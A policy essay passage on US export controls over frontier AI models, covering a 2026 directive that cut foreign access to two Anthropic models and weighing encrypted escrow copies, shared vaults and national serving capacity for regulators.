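American export controls cover technology and software as well as physical goods. They can also apply inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences to export closed weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May, just before developers had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

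On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide.

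On 26 June, the government let a small group of vetted users return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Mondaq reports that these were the first export controls used to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Legion, a legal technology company, has sued over its Canadian teams' loss of access.

The letter to Anthropic, as RUSI quotes it, covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including the company's own employees. Read literally, it would have prevented a British evaluator from using the models through an API in London or at Anthropic's offices in California. A foreign regulator relying on access at the company's premises could have lost it as quickly as any customer.

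Khawam notes that the legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export is open to question. Sending the weights to a server in Brussels would much more clearly count as an export. If the Commission demanded them while an American directive was in force, the developer could face an EU fine for refusing or American penalties for complying. Wilful violations of US export law are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

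Encryption partly solves this problem. Since 2016, US rules have generally not treated sending or storing properly encrypted, unclassified technology as an export, provided that no unauthorised person receives the means to decrypt it and that it isn't stored in certain countries. A developer might therefore be able to place an encrypted copy in a European vault without a licence. But giving a European official the key could require the same licence as sending the unencrypted file. The copy would be safe from deletion, but the United States could still stop the regulator from opening it.

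Splitting the key among several holders doesn't solve this problem. If opening the copy requires an American holder's share, the US government can block access by ordering that holder not to cooperate. If European holders can open it without an American share, the US government has reason to treat the deposit as an export of the complete model from the start.

### The case for national copies

The June directive gives other governments a serious argument for holding their own copies. Suppose a model contributes to an accident at a German hospital and the United States then cuts off foreign access. German investigators could keep testing it only if there were a usable copy in Europe.

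Advocates of this exact arrangement are hard to find. RUSI points out that allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight, but it does not propose escrow copies of American models. It expects such losses to increase pressure for sovereign AI, meaning models that countries develop themselves. It mentions the Commission's plans for European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a British industrial group that intends to build a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

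A copy for investigators would also do little for the hospital's patients. To replace a cut-off service, a government would need permission to run the model and enough chips to serve everyone who relied on it. Suppose that a million health workers each need 10,000 tokens a day. At the earlier assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second for two eight-chip servers, the government would need

(1,000,000 × 10,000) ÷ (1,000 × 86,400) ≈ 116 pairs of servers,

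or 1,856 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, they would cost about $49 million a year. Efficient serving software could reduce this considerably, but demand would also peak during working hours. The government would have to reserve the chips in advance, since a 90-minute warning would leave no time to find them. It would also have to maintain the model without the developer's updates.

For most public services, a tested open-weight model would be a better precaution than an escrow copy. It might be less capable than the best closed model, but a hospital could start using it before a crisis, and no foreign government could withdraw it. The argument for using escrow to keep access to a model is therefore stronger for accident investigations, which need the same model that was involved in the accident.

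The main reply is that every national copy adds to the risk of theft. BSA comes closest to making this argument. It calls weights valuable targets for states and organised criminals, and warns that compulsory access in the EU would set a precedent for countries with weaker security or hostile intentions. BSA was objecting to access in general, not to a network of national vaults, but an American developer that had given copies to the EU and Britain would still find it harder to refuse other governments where it did business.

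Copies can also spread after the first transfer. Article 78 allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. A developer would want any European deposit law to exclude weights from these exchanges.

Allied governments could limit the number of copies by sharing one site outside the United States. Investigators from each country could test the model there, and the governments not hosting the site could keep only the model's hash. The site would still need an American licence that let it operate during a later dispute. The United States would give up some of the control it used in June 2026, so its allies would probably have to negotiate the terms before they needed them.
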